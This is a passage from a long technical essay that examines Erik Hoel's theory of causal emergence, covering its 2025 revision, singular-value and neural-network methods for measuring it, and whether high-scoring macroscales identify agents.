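Hoel also mentions that some physical systems may be provably undecidable, which means that no general method could answer certain questions about their future. This does not help his argument, because an undecidable system can be deterministic, with exactly one successor for every state, and he himself insists that prediction and causation are different.

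Hoel's third reply is that a model with no noise from outside would have to include the whole universe. Nobody would be left outside such a model to intervene, so on Pearl's account of causation it would contain no causes. The chain with its dial shows that a closed model can be small, since an experimenter could set all 56 of its states from outside and then leave it alone. But a real system always has some further influence from its surroundings, so Hoel is right that a completely closed model of one would have to be enormous. His reply is effective against someone who defines causes by intervention and holds that all causal power lies in a complete microscopic description of the universe. But it removes causal power from every scale of that description equally, so it gives the macroscale no advantage.

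## What does Causal Emergence 2.0 change?

Hoel had suggested that his critics ask whether measures of causation other than effective information (EI) also favour the macroscale. Comolatti and Hoel examined this question for measures from philosophy, psychology and statistics, first in a 2022 preprint and then in the published version, *Consilience in Causation*. They concluded that nearly all of these measures combine the same two quantities, and in 2025 Hoel rebuilt his theory on those quantities.

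### What the other measures have in common

For a cause c and an effect e, the two quantities are:

- sufficiency, s = P(e | c), the probability of the effect if the experimenter brings about the cause
- necessity, n = 1 − P(e | not c), which is high if the effect rarely follows when she brings about something else instead

The table shows five measures for two imperfect light switches, each up half of the time. The faulty bulb from earlier lights 80% of the time when the switch is up and never when it is down, so s = 0.8 and n = 1. The "stray" bulb always lights when the switch is up, but also lights 20% of the time when the switch is down, so s = 1 and n = 0.8.

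| Measure | Formula | Faulty bulb | Stray bulb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance (after David Hume) | P(c) × P(not c) × (s + n − 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ellery Eells | s + n − 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Patrick Suppes | P(not c) × (s + n − 1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| David Lewis | (s + n − 1) / s | 1 | 0.8 |
| Patricia Cheng | (s + n − 1) / n | 0.8 | 1 |

All five measures contain s + n − 1, which is how much the cause raises the probability of the effect, but they can give different scores. Lewis's measure gives a full score to any cause that is strictly necessary, and Cheng's gives one to any cause that is strictly sufficient. Comolatti and Hoel add that researchers keep reinventing the same formulas. For example, under certain assumptions, three measures that Judea Pearl defined are the same as those of Eells, Lewis and Cheng.

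To calculate necessity, we have to decide which alternatives to the cause count. Comolatti and Hoel give the example of a friend who promised to water your plant and didn't, so that it died. The plant would have lived if the friend had watered it, but it would also have lived if the Queen of England had. If every possible intervention counts equally, her failure to water the plant caused its death as much as the friend's did. They therefore tried three intervention distributions:

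- equal probability for every state
- the frequencies with which the system visits each state in the long run
- a "local" distribution, which covers only the actual state and states that differ from it in a few elements

Comolatti and Hoel describe twelve measures of causation, several of them identical, and calculated them for a model with 16 microstates in two groups of eight. Every microstate leads to some microstate in the other group, so the two macrostates always alternate. While keeping this alternation, they varied how reliably each microstate leads to one main target and how many microstates share a target. Each measure was higher at the macroscale than at the microscale in some conditions. The results were similar with groups of thirteen and three, and in a network of noisy logic gates.

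The exception was average EI calculated with the long-run frequencies, as Aaronson had predicted. Comolatti and Hoel reply that this is ordinary mutual information, which they don't consider a measure of causation. They also doubt two other measures that gave odd results, one favouring the macroscale in every condition and the other averaging out to zero. Doubting these measures is slightly awkward in a paper that argues from the agreement between measures.

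The test was also easy to pass, because the macroscale of the main model is perfect by construction. Any measure with a fixed maximum must therefore favour it whenever the microscale is imperfect. The result is good evidence that EI is unusual in having a maximum that grows with the number of states, but weaker evidence that macroscales have stronger causes in real systems.

### Scoring a scale

Hoel calls sufficiency and necessity the *causal primitives* (CP). He treats determinism as the information-theoretic version of sufficiency, and *specificity*, which is 1 − degeneracy, as that of necessity. A scale's score is the sum of the pair, averaged over the system, minus 1:

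- CP = sufficiency + necessity − 1
- CP = determinism + specificity − 1

Hoel uses both versions and expects them to behave alike. The second equals effectiveness, which is EI without the factor log₂ n.

The larger change is that Hoel no longer looks for one winning scale. The procedure runs as follows:

1. List the possible groupings of the microstates and discard those that misrepresent the microscale.
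2. Calculate CP for the rest. The endpoint is the grouping with the highest CP, or, in a tie, the one with the most macrostates.
3. Find the longest path from the microscale to the endpoint, in which each grouping merges some of the groups of the one before.
4. Credit each grouping on the path with the change in CP since the previous one. The total gain is the system's causal emergence.

The first step addresses an earlier objection. In his preprint, Hoel describes dropping an imaginary walker on each state and comparing the microscale and macroscale predictions of where it will be over the next five time steps. He discards the grouping if the predictions differ at all. The "leaking" system in the previous section fails at once, because a walker in state 1 never moves straight to state 3, but the grouped model gives it a 10% chance of doing so. The check works well for matrices that a theorist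 writes down, but a matrix estimated from data would contain small errors, so hardly any grouping would match exactly.

Hoel's example is a chain with eight states. Each of the first four has a successor of its own, and the last four share one row of transition probabilities and lead only to one another. CP is 0.66 at the microscale and 1 when the last four states form one macrostate. The intermediate figures here follow from his formulas:

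| Number of states | EI (bits) | log₂ n | CP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | |
| 7 | 2.13 | 2.81 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 2.58 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 1 | 0.13 |

Merging further adds nothing, because CP is already at its maximum. Hoel interprets the table to mean that the microscale contributes about two thirds of the system's causal workings and the coarser scales contribute the rest. He regards this as a gentler reply to the exclusion argument than his first one, because the macroscale no longer excludes the microscale.

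However, this division depends on starting at the microscale. If we started with the five-state description, it would already score 1, and the microscale would add nothing. Starting at the microscale is reasonable if the question is what macroscales add to a microscale that everyone accepts. But the two thirds credited to the microscale depends on the order in which we count, so it isn't a property of the system alone.

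### Where the gain comes from

The old and new theories differ most clearly on the *block model*, Hoel's system of eight states in which each state leads at random to a member of its own group of four. EI is the same at both scales, but CP is higher at the macroscale, which Hoel presents as an advantage of the new theory. The following table shows the values, calculated by hand from his formulas.

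| | Eight states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next state before the experimenter reveals her intervention | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Entropy of the next state afterwards | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| EI | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Determinism | 1/3 | 1 |
| Specificity | 1 | 1 |
| CP (determinism and specificity) | 1/3 | 1 |

Uncertainty about the next state falls from 2 bits to zero because the coarser description doesn't specify which member of the group comes next. Even without that description, somebody who knows the exact present state can predict the next group with certainty. Knowing the present state provides 1 bit of information at both scales. The score triples because we divide that bit by 3 at the microscale and by 1 at the macroscale.

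This holds more generally. For any intervention distribution,

CP (determinism and specificity) = I(present state; next state) / log₂ n

If the experimenter runs the same trials at both scales, grouping the states cannot increase the numerator of this fraction, because of the data processing inequality. Any gain in this version of CP must then come from a smaller denominator.

If each scale weights its own states equally, some of the gain in CP can come from the change in weights. In Hoel's original chain of seven noisy states and one stable one, CP rises from 0.18 at the microscale to 1 at the macroscale. Applying the macroscale's weights to the microstates raises their CP to 0.33. The remaining 0.67 comes from dividing by a smaller logarithm, since the macroscale has fewer states.

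Hoel avoids Aaronson's objection in its original form, because CP can still be higher at the macroscale when the macroscale's probabilities follow from the microscale's. He shows this with the block model, using its long-run frequencies at both scales. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because the system never moves between the two groups. Its long-run frequencies therefore depend on where it starts, and those that put half of the weight on each group are the same as equal weights. But CP also rises with other weights, from 0.16 to 0.47 if one group has 90% of the weight. It is zero at both scales only if one group has all the weight.

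Hoel has not shown that the macroscale carries more information about what happens next. His new score divides the information that a description provides by the most that a description of that size could provide. The macroscale's higher score is therefore a gain in economy, like the one that comes from dividing channel capacity by log₂ n, and a reductionist can accept it. When states are weighted by their long-run frequencies, the numerator is also the mutual information that Comolatti and Hoel reject as a measure of causation.

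### Does the other version of the score agree?

Sufficiency and necessity involve no logarithm, so a defender of the theory could say that the gain appears in them without any division by size. In the block model, each microstate leads to a given member of its group with probability 1/4, so its sufficiency is 1/4. If the experimenter picks one of the other seven states, three of them can lead to the same effect, each with probability 1/4. Necessity is therefore 1 − (3/7 × 1/4) = 25/28, and CP is 1/4 + 25/28 − 1 = 1/7. At the macroscale, sufficiency, necessity and CP are all 1.

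The gain is 6/7, larger than the 2/3 from determinism and specificity. Hoel reports in his preprint that the gain in sufficiency and necessity equals a quantity from matrix algebra, which he uses as a shortcut for larger systems. For the block model, that quantity is also 6/7.

The two versions agree that there is a gain, but the new one also mixes two changes, because grouping the states alters the description of the effect as well as that of the cause. We can separate them by asking how well a single microstate causes the next *group*:

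| Cause | Effect | Sufficiency | Necessity | CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | One state | 1/4 | 25/28 | 1/7 |
| One state | The group | 1 | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| The group | The group | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Half of the gain comes from describing the effect more coarsely while the cause is still a single microstate, because a microstate is more sufficient for a group of possible next states than for one exact state. The other half comes from describing the cause more coarsely too, and it is entirely a gain in necessity. Any of the four states in the group would have led to the same next group, so no single one of them was needed.

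This second half repeats the thermostat argument and is the stronger part of the case for macroscales, but it depends on which alternatives the experimenter considers. If she weights all the states equally, three of the seven alternatives to a microstate are other members of its own group. If she compared the microstate only with states in the other group, its necessity would be 1 and the group would have no advantage as a cause.

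### The effect of irrelevant detail

Under the old theory, extra microstates that did nothing could hide causal emergence by making the groups equal in size. Causal Emergence 2.0 improves on this because they can no longer hide it, but they can still change its amount.

Suppose each position of a perfect switch has k interchangeable variants, which lead to one another at random. The block model is the case k = 4. The microscale's CP is 1/log₂(2k) when calculated from determinism and specificity, and 1/(2k − 1) when calculated from sufficiency and necessity. With 512 variants, these scores are 0.1 and about 0.001, while the two-state description still scores 1. Causal emergence therefore approaches its maximum as we distinguish more variants that make no difference to how the switch works.

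Adding a different kind of detail reduces causal emergence instead. If we add an unconnected three-bit memory that never changes, the microscale of the block model has 64 states and 4 bits of EI, so its CP is 4/6. The best grouping merges the interchangeable states and keeps the memory, and its CP is 1. Causal emergence falls from 2/3 to 1/3, although the block model itself hasn't changed, because CP averages over unconnected systems while EI adds up across them. Causal emergence therefore depends on where the modeller draws the system's boundary.

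Hoel still recommends equal weights at each scale. He no longer needs them to find a gain, but the choice of weights affects the size of the gain and can affect which grouping scores best.

### Emergent complexity

Dividing the gain between scales lets Hoel ask whether a system has one important macroscale or several. He defines *emergent complexity* as the entropy of the gains along the path. If a path has L steps after the microscale, and pᵢ is the fraction of the total gain that comes from step i, then

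emergent complexity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

It is zero if one step provides the whole gain and log₂ L if all L steps contribute equally. Hoel calls a system *top-heavy* if most of the gain comes near the coarse end of the path.

Hoel compares two systems with eight states each. In the first, two groups of four interchangeable states make up the obvious macroscale, and no intermediate scale stands out. The microscale contributes 0.14 and the last merger 0.18, out of a total of 0.41. Emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In the second, one state in each group behaves differently from the rest of its group. The total gain is only 0.13, but it is spread more evenly across the path, and the preprint gives an emergent complexity of 2.07 bits. The published paper gives 2.56 bits for what Hoel describes as the same system. A path from eight states to two has at most six steps, so the maximum is log₂ 6 = 2.58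 bits, and the published figure would mean that all the steps contribute almost equally.

We can reconstruct the top-heavy system. If each state stays within its group six times out of seven and lands on any member with equal probability, Hoel's formulas give all of his published figures when we merge states from the two groups in turn:

| Number of states | EI (bits) | CP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
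| 8 | 0.41 | 0.14 | |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

EI never rises above its starting value, while CP triples. The reconstruction also helps explain why the system looks top-heavy. The logarithm of the number of states falls from 1.58 to 1 in the last step, from three states to two, which is the largest proportional drop on the path. If EI stayed constant, that step would still provide 55% of the gain in CP, compared with 65% here. A good part of the top-heaviness therefore comes from the formula and would appear in any system of this size whose EI hardly changes along the path.

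The order of the mergers matters too. If we merge all of one group before starting on the other, the path has the same length, but CP falls from 0.14 to 0.12 before it rises. Some gains are then negative, and the entropy formula is undefined for negative fractions. Hoel acknowledges that choosing a single path is a limitation of the theory, since a system can have many incompatible paths.

### Engineering emergence

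Jansma and Hoel remove that limitation by considering every grouping at once. They compare each grouping with all the finer ones that can be merged to form it, and its credit is the amount by which its CP exceeds the *highest* CP among them. Groupings with a positive credit make up the system's *emergent hierarchy*. One of their examples has five states: a source, two states that form a cycle, and two end states. Only five of the 52 possible groupings have a positive credit, and the largest belongs to the intuitive division into source, cycle and end states.

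The credits no longer always add up to the highest CP, so they can't be read as shares of it. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge this and leave it to future work to find a scheme whose credits do. They still measure complexity by how evenly the gains spread between finer and coarser groupings, but now also by how much the credits differ among groupings with the same number of macrostates. A system is complex if both measures are high, which they describe as a literal form of being "scale-free" because no one scale dominates.

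Network scientists use "scale-free" differently, for networks in which a few nodes have very many links. To compare the two meanings, Jansma and Hoel grew networks of 40 nodes in which new nodes prefer to attach to well-connected ones, and treated each node as a state and each link as a possible transition. The gains lay close to the microscale when this preference was weak and near the coarsest scale when it was strong. Complexity peaked at around the strength of preference that produces a standard scale-free network. These results come from only five simulated networks at each setting, and from a sample of paths because a 40-state system has far too many groupings to check them all.

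Jansma and Hoel also show how to use cycles to design a system in which only one macroscale has a positive credit. Suppose that each of three states stays put with probability 0.2 and moves to the next one in a ring with probability 0.8, while a fourth state always stays put. The microscale's CP is 0.73. Merging two of the three ring states lowers it to 0.59, because the system sometimes stays in the merged pair and sometimes leaves it. Merging all three raises CP to 1, a credit of 0.27, and no other grouping beats the microscale. The same construction works for larger systems, and one published example isolates one macroscale among 877 possible groupings. The method designs a transition matrix, and building a physical device that has that matrix is a separate problem.

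### How much of the earlier criticism remains?

Jansma and Hoel write that earlier mathematical criticisms, for which they cite Eberhardt and Lee's paper, no longer apply to the new theory. This is true of some of the problems the paper raises. In its "swapping" system, states 1 and 2 exchange places and state 3 stays put. The best grouping by EI had three states for one time step but two states for two time steps, whereas the best by CP has two states in both cases. The tie between three groupings of a four-state system also disappears, because merging all three interchangeable states now gives a score of 1.

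The drawback of this stability is that the new score strongly favours coarse descriptions. If states 1 and 2 each stay put 99% of the time, somebody who knows which of them the system is in can predict the next state almost perfectly. The three-state description has a CP of 0.97, but the two-state one, which merges states 1 and 2, has a CP of 1 and so becomes the endpoint, although the merger discards 0.53 bits. Hoel can reply that the microscale keeps its CP of 0.97 and that the macroscale adds only 0.03. This is a good answer for somebody who wants the whole hierarchy, but it is less helpful for somebody who wants to choose a single scale. Hoel suggests that such a person could bring back the size term.

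Independent replies to the 2025 theory seem to be scarce so far, and the criticisms that Hoel and Jansma answer all concern the older version. One of those criticisms may also apply to the new version. Jansma and Hoel do not apply the consistency check because they found that it made no significant difference to their results, but they do not show the data. The check does make a difference in the leaking system, where merging states 1 and 2 gives a chance of leaking that is wrong for both. That merger raised EI by only 0.03 bits in the old theory, but in the new one, without the check, it raises CP from 0.46 to 0.76.

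## Can these quantities be measured in large systems?

Most of the systems discussed so far have only a few states, and a theorist wrote down their transition matrices. Cells, brains and large artificial neural networks have far more states, and their matrices are unknown.

### Too many groupings and too many states

The number of possible groupings rises from 4,140 for eight states to about 5 × 10¹³ for twenty. A computer that scored a million groupings a second would need more than a year and a half for the twenty-state system. Jansma and Hoel scored every grouping of their eight-state systems, but for their 40-state networks they used a greedy search, which works upwards from the microscale along a sample of routes and chooses mergers that look good at each step.

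Greedy searches can miss good groupings. In the ring of three states from the previous section, merging all three states raises the score but merging only two lowers it, so a search that accepts only improvements would never leave the microscale. Following several routes reduces this risk but does not remove it.

The number of states is also a problem, because it doubles with each two-state unit added. Ten units have 1,024 states, so their transition matrix has more than a million entries. A hundred units have about 10³⁰ states, and nobody could store that matrix, let alone group its rows.

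Researchers also have to fill in the matrix, including the rows for states the system has never visited, because EI counts them too. Jansma and Hoel assume that every probability is known, but estimating the probabilities from a recording can produce large errors. Suppose that ten units behave completely at random, so their true EI is zero, and that a researcher has seen the system leave each of its 1,024 states exactly once. Every row of her matrix then contains a single 1, as if the system were deterministic, and she estimates EI at about 9.2 bits out of a possible 10. If she groups the states into two halves, she has 512 observations for each row and her estimate is close to zero. Short recordings therefore inflate EI most at the microscale, which can hide causal emergence.

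### Singular values

Jiang Zhang and colleagues avoid the search in *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD*. They start from the fact that EI is highest when every state has exactly one successor and one predecessor, so the system could be run backwards. They call the transition matrix of such a system *dynamically reversible* and measure how close other matrices come to being reversible.

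They use *singular value decomposition* (SVD), a standard way to split a matrix into independent patterns. Here each pattern is a way two sets of starting probabilities can differ, and its *singular value* measures how strongly that difference survives one time step. A value of zero means the step erases the difference. In Hoel's chain of seven noisy states and one stable one, starting in the first state or the second gives the same probabilities for the next state, so the pattern that distinguishes these two starts has a value of zero.

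Zhang and colleagues add up the singular values:

Γ = σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σₙ

For a system with n states, Γ cannot exceed n, and it reaches n only if the matrix is reversible. If r of the values are above zero and r is smaller than n, the system has what they call *clear* causal emergence, with the score

Γ/r − Γ/n

This is the average over the patterns that survive minus the average over all patterns. The formula doesn't use any grouping, and a computer can decompose a matrix with 1,024 rows in seconds. The figures for the AND gates below are theirs, and the other figures follow from their formulas.

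| System | Non-zero singular values | Γ | Γ/n | Γ/r | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-state cycle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Eight-state chain | 1, 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Six perfect AND gates | eight, from 1 to 5.2 | 20.39 | 0.32 | 2.55 | 2.23 |
| Four states of pure noise | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

The first two rows show the desired results. Grouping gives no gain for the cycle, and the chain has two surviving patterns, which match its two natural macrostates.

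The score for the AND gates is meant to be the largest improvement that a good grouping could bring, but it is calculated from an average of 2.55, and no transition matrix can have an average above 1. When Zhang and colleagues group the 64 states into eight, the new matrix has an average of exactly 1, so the improvement is 0.68, not 2.23.

The last row is a bigger problem because pure noise scores as high as the eight-state chain, although its EI is zero and no grouping can raise it. Zhang and colleagues describe causal emergence as redundancy in the transition matrix, and noise is redundant because all its rows are the same. But a system whose present has no influence on its future should not count as having strong macroscale causes. They report that EI and log₂ Γ rise together in simulated matrices, and they prove that EI must lie between two limits set by Γ. That makes Γ a rough guide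 to EI, which is weaker than the equivalence they claim between the two theories. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* also treats EI and reversibility as measures suited to different questions.

A matrix estimated from data rarely has singular values of exactly zero, so the modeller has to choose a threshold and ignore the values below it. Zhang and colleagues call the result *vague* causal emergence. When they added a little random noise to the matrix of a 16-state network, four values still stood well above the rest, and the score fell only from 0.75 to 0.69. If the values declined smoothly, the number of macrostates would depend on where the modeller set the threshold.

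The method can also produce a grouping:

1. Decompose the matrix and choose a threshold. Suppose r values lie above it.
2. Describe each row of the matrix by its position along the r strongest patterns, which takes r numbers instead of n.
3. Sort the rows into r clusters of similar rows. Each cluster is a macrostate.
4. Average the rows in each cluster to build the smaller matrix, weighting each microstate by how often the system visits it in the long run.

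The last step departs from Hoel's theory, which weights the microstates in a group equally. The step keeps the macroscale's long-run frequencies correct, but it makes the result depend again on what the system usually does, which equal weights were meant to prevent.

Zhang and colleagues' method deals with the search, but they acknowledge that the transition matrix is hard to estimate from data and that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SVD-based Causal Emergence for Gaussian Iterative Systems*, partly remove this obstacle for systems with continuous variables and bell-shaped noise. They decompose tables of how the variables vary together, which are only 100 × 100 for a hundred variables.

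### Neural networks that look for the macroscale

The other main approach learns both the grouping and the dynamics from recordings. Zhang and Liu built the first version, the Neural Information Squeezer. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, extended it to search directly for the macroscale with the highest EI. Their program, NIS+, trains several small neural networks together:

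1. An encoder compresses the measurements at one moment, say 64 numbers, into a shorter list, say eight. The short list is the macrostate.
2. A second network predicts the next macrostate from the present one.
3. A decoder expands the prediction back into 64 numbers, filling in the discarded detail with random noise. The result has to be close to what the system really did.
4. A further network works backwards and guesses the present macrostate from the next one. The encoder learns to produce macrostates that make this guess easy.
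5. The researchers repeat the training with macrostates of different lengths and compare their EI with that of a model that discards nothing.

Step 4 raises EI because mutual information is the same in both directions. Equal weights fix the uncertainty about the present macrostate before the next one is known, so the program can raise EI only by reducing the uncertainty that remains once it is known. Step 3 stops the program from reaching a high EI with a macrostate that gives no useful information about the system.

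The recordings do not contain equal weights, so Yang and colleagues imitate them. They give each observation the weight

w = (probability under a uniform distribution) / (probability in the data)

Suppose a light switch is up in 900 of 1,000 records and down in 100. Each "up" record gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each "down" record a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, so each position counts as 500 records. For continuous macrostates, the program estimates the probabilities by smoothing the data, and repeats this every 1,000 rounds of training because the encoder keeps changing.

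If the switch was never down in the data, there are no records of that state to reweight, and the network's prediction for it is a guess. Reweighting also leaves hidden common causes in place. If we reweighted the months so that high and low swimwear sales counted equally, swimwear sales would still predict air conditioner sales, because summer would still drive both. Jansma and Hoel point out that observing a state and setting the system to it give the same transition probabilities if the record captures the system's entire state and nothing else affects what happens next. Yang and colleagues assume there are no unobserved variables, which is safe for a simulation but seldom for a living system.

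Their first simulation was an epidemic with two underlying quantities, the shares of healthy and infected people, which they copied into four noisy measurements. NIS+ recovered the underlying dynamics and predicted ten steps ahead better than the other neural networks they tried. It kept this advantage when they left a third of the data out of training, including every case in which few healthy people remained.

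The second simulation had sixteen birds in two flocks that turned in different directions. The birds' positions and velocities made up 64 numbers. Causal emergence was highest with eight macroscopic numbers. Four of these depended mainly on one flock and four on the other, so the program had found the flocks by itself. Yang and colleagues then added two kinds of noise. Random turns by the birds lowered causal emergence, because the flocks became less coherent. Errors in measuring the birds raised it, until predictions became too poor to trust. These errors did not change how the birds flew, so part of the score can reflect how badly the system was measured.

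Comparing scales also requires choosing between total EI and EI per variable. Because the range of the interventions affects total EI, Yang and colleagues divide it by the number of variables, as does *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* (2024). This cancels the effect of the range, but it also removes the penalty for discarding variables. If a microscale has four variables with 3 bits each and a macroscale has one variable with 4 bits, total EI falls from 12 bits to 4, but EI per variable rises from 3 to 4, which counts as causal emergence. As with the scores in Causal Emergence 2.0, this is a gain in efficiency.

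### Brains watching a film

Yang and colleagues also applied NIS+ to brain scans of 830 people who had watched the same film clip. The scans record changes in blood flow, which follow neural activity, at about 140,000 points. The researchers averaged the recordings within each of 100 brain regions, trained the program on data from 800 people and tested it on the other 30.

In people watching a film, causal emergence was highest when a single number represented the whole brain at each moment. That number depended most on visual areas, as one might expect. With 27 numbers, causal emergence was negative, although those models predicted the scans better over several steps. Yang and colleagues suspect that the 27-number models had fitted chance patterns in the training data. In 50 people at rest, causal emergence peaked at seven numbers, the same as the number of subnetworks in the researchers'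 brain atlas.

The study used recorded scans without intervening on any brain, and the reweighting only imitates equal interventions over the activity that happened to occur. The data also leave out a common cause, the film, which drove activity in every brain with the same sequence of images. A number that roughly tracked the film would therefore predict its own next value well even if it had little causal influence inside the brain. EI is also supposed to depend on the mechanism and not on what the system happens to be doing, but the best scale changed from one number during the film to seven at rest. The study is good evidence that a very short summary can predict much of this activity, but weak evidence that the brain's causes lie at that scale.

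### Proteins and other networks

Some researchers avoid the exponential growth in the number of states by analysing a network's connections instead of its activity. They treat each node as a state and imagine a walker who moves along a randomly chosen link at each step. A network of 5,000 nodes then has 5,000 states, whereas 5,000 two-state units would together have 2⁵⁰⁰⁰.

For example, suppose that four nodes each have a single link, to a central hub. A walker at the hub moves to each of the four with probability 1/4, and a walker at any of the four always returns to the hub. EI is 0.72 bits. If we merge the four outer nodes, the walker alternates between two states and EI rises to 1 bit. Zhang and colleagues applied their singular-value method in the same way to a simulated network of 100 nodes in five communities, and exactly five singular values were clearly larger than the rest.

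Klein, Hoel and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to maps of which proteins in a cell interact. Klein and Hoel had already found that biological networks have lower EI than technological ones, and in *Evolution and emergence* the team asked at which scale researchers should analyse such noisy and degenerate systems. The study covers more than 1,800 species and 8,782,166 interactions, an average of almost 5,000 per species.

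The scale of this study is impressive, but its interventions are imaginary. Putting a walker on a protein does not correspond to anything an experimenter does to a cell. An interaction map shows which proteins can bind to each other, but little about what happens to one protein when another becomes more abundant. EI on such a map measures how predictable a random route through it would be, and we need separate evidence to know whether that reflects causes in the cell. One possible link is Jansma and Hoel's suggestion that emergent systems may be better at withstanding the loss of microscale parts. Biologists could test this with real interventions, by disabling proteins in living cells.

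### Artificial neural networks

Artificial neural networks suit these measures better in one respect. Researchers can set any unit to any value, rerun the network and record everything that follows, so they do not need to reweight old data.

Yang and colleagues calculate EI for a trained network as a whole by treating its average prediction error as noise around its output and feeding it inputs spread evenly over a fixed range. The noise is needed because the network always produces the same output for the same input, and a perfectly reliable relation between continuous values would have unlimited EI. By their formula, EI rises by 1 bit per variable if the output responds twice as strongly to the input, or if the error halves.

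This is a real intervention, but on a model of the system rather than the system itself, so poor training looks like a noisy mechanism. If the microscale model is harder to train because it has more variables to predict, its larger errors lower its EI and make the macroscale's EI look higher by comparison. Yang and colleagues warn that too little training data can lead the program to identify causal emergence wrongly.

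*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* describes a second use for EI, as a training goal that may help networks handle conditions not covered by their training data. The bird simulation offers some support for this. When the birds started outside the area covered by the training data, NIS+ predicted their flight better than the older version, which does not maximise EI, at every distance tested. These models are small, though. The epidemic model has 37,404 parameters, compared with billions in large language models.

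A researcher could run the same calculation between two layers inside a larger network by setting the first layer's units at random. She would again have to choose a range of values, and most of the combinations she tested would never occur when the network processes real text or images. It makes sense to count a light switch position that the family never uses, but it is harder to justify giving equal weight to billions of internal states that no input could produce. Those states would dominate the score, and we would learn little from them about how the network works.

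## Does the scale with the most causal power mark out an agent?

Even a perfect measurement of effective information (EI) shows only which description of a system scores highest. Hoel draws the larger conclusion that causal emergence helps explain how agents with intentions and goals can exist in a world of particles that have neither.

### Why atoms make a poor model of an agent

Hoel made this argument in his 2017 essay *Agent Above, Atom Below*, starting from the fact that living things constantly replace their material. If a body replaced a tenth of its atoms every day, a given atom would have a 4% chance of remaining after thirty days. A causal model that named particular atoms would soon describe things outside the body. But "when she is thirsty, she walks to the tap" would still be true a month later. In a discussion of the essay, Hoel says that a causal relationship at the microscale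 may decay at once while one at the macroscale stays stable. He thinks this poor fit between an agent and its microscale model makes causal emergence more likely.

In the essay, Hoel also argues that behaviour looks purposeful because being in the world adds new routes between brain states. He imagines Romeo's brain in isolation, with a map of which states lead to which others. Once Romeo is back in the world, there are new routes between the same states. For example, Romeo decides to climb a wall, and as a result he sees Juliet. Hoel compares this to wiring a feedforward neural network's outputs back to its inputs. He stays neutral on whether the purposes are real. He concludes that describing an agent in terms of atoms "will always be a failure of causal model fitting".

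The argument from replacement shows that we need a macroscale to say what counts as part of an agent, but not that the macroscale has more causal power. A microscale model of the whole house, including the air, food and water, would follow every atom into and out of the body. It would be impossibly large, but it would not go out of date as the body's atoms were replaced. However, it would not identify which atoms belong to the person at a given moment.

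The Romeo argument is right that the surroundings can add to a system's causal structure. For example, a controller with a sensor and a motor that copies the sensor has 1 bit of EI if the sensor receives only random input, but 2 bits if the surroundings feed the motor's state back to the sensor. But a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker forms the same kind of loop and has no purpose. The extra bit also belongs to the controller and its surroundings together. Hoel accepts this in Romeo's case, saying that the full causal structure of Romeo's brain does not supervene on the brain alone.

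### Grain, boundary and goals

The phrase "the scale of an agent" can run together three questions:

- **Grain:** how finely should we describe the system?
- **Boundary:** what belongs to the system and what belongs to its surroundings?
- **Goals:** is the system trying to achieve anything?

For a thirsty person, the grain might be neurons or brain regions, the boundary might be the brain or the body, and the goal is a drink. A peak in EI is relevant only to the grain, and only after somebody has chosen a system to describe. *Emergence as the conversion of information* similarly distinguishes "whole versus parts" emergence from "macro versus micro" emergence. Elements may behave differently together than in isolation, but we can't infer from that alone what a finer description of them would miss.

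It might seem that we could find the boundary by calculating EI for different candidate systems and choosing the highest. This does not work, because, as we saw, EI adds up over parts that do not interact. The reason is that if A and B have no effect on each other, the probability of their joint next state is

p(a′, b′ | a, b) = p(a′ | a) × p(b′ | b)

Setting the pair to every joint state equally often also sets each part to each of its own states equally often. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so

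EI(A and B) = EI(A) + EI(B)

Effective information (EI) adds up across unconnected systems. A faulty light switch in Lima with 0.61 bits and an identical one in Oslo have 1.22 bits between them, and a hundred identical programs that never exchanged a message would have a hundred times the EI of one. The gain from coarse-graining also adds up. Two unconnected copies of Hoel's eight-state chain have 1.09 bits at the microscale and 2 bits at the best macroscale, so their causal emergence is 0.91 bits, twice that of one chain.

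If we set everything outside a part at random, the data processing inequality also guarantees that the whole has at least as much EI as the part. A search for the highest EI at a fixed grain could therefore always choose the widest boundary available. The causal primitives score of Causal Emergence 2.0 averages over unconnected parts, so it can favor boundaries that are too narrow. A single switch that never moves gets a perfect score, and adding anything less reliable lowers the score.

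EI over a whole system also leaves out the system's effects on its surroundings, because it measures only how strongly the system determines its own next state. If somebody cuts the cable between a ship's autopilot and its rudder, the autopilot's transition matrix and EI stay the same. The autopilot's influence on the rudder falls to zero, but detecting this requires a separate calculation, from the autopilot's state to the rudder's next position. This is a serious omission because we mostly recognise agents by their effects on the world.

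### Causal emergence without goals

Many systems with causal emergence have no goals, such as the ring of AND gates and the simulated epidemic from earlier sections. Hoel adds most cellular automata, which are grids of cells that switch on or off according to the states of their neighbours. In reply to a reader, he says that causal emergence needs only degeneracy, which most of these automata have.

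The Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton, also provides a test of the argument from replacement. Its "gliders" are patterns of five live cells that travel diagonally across the grid and regain their shape every four steps. Different cells make up a glider at different times, so it keeps its identity while its material changes. The same is true of a candle flame, but neither a glider nor a flame wants anything.

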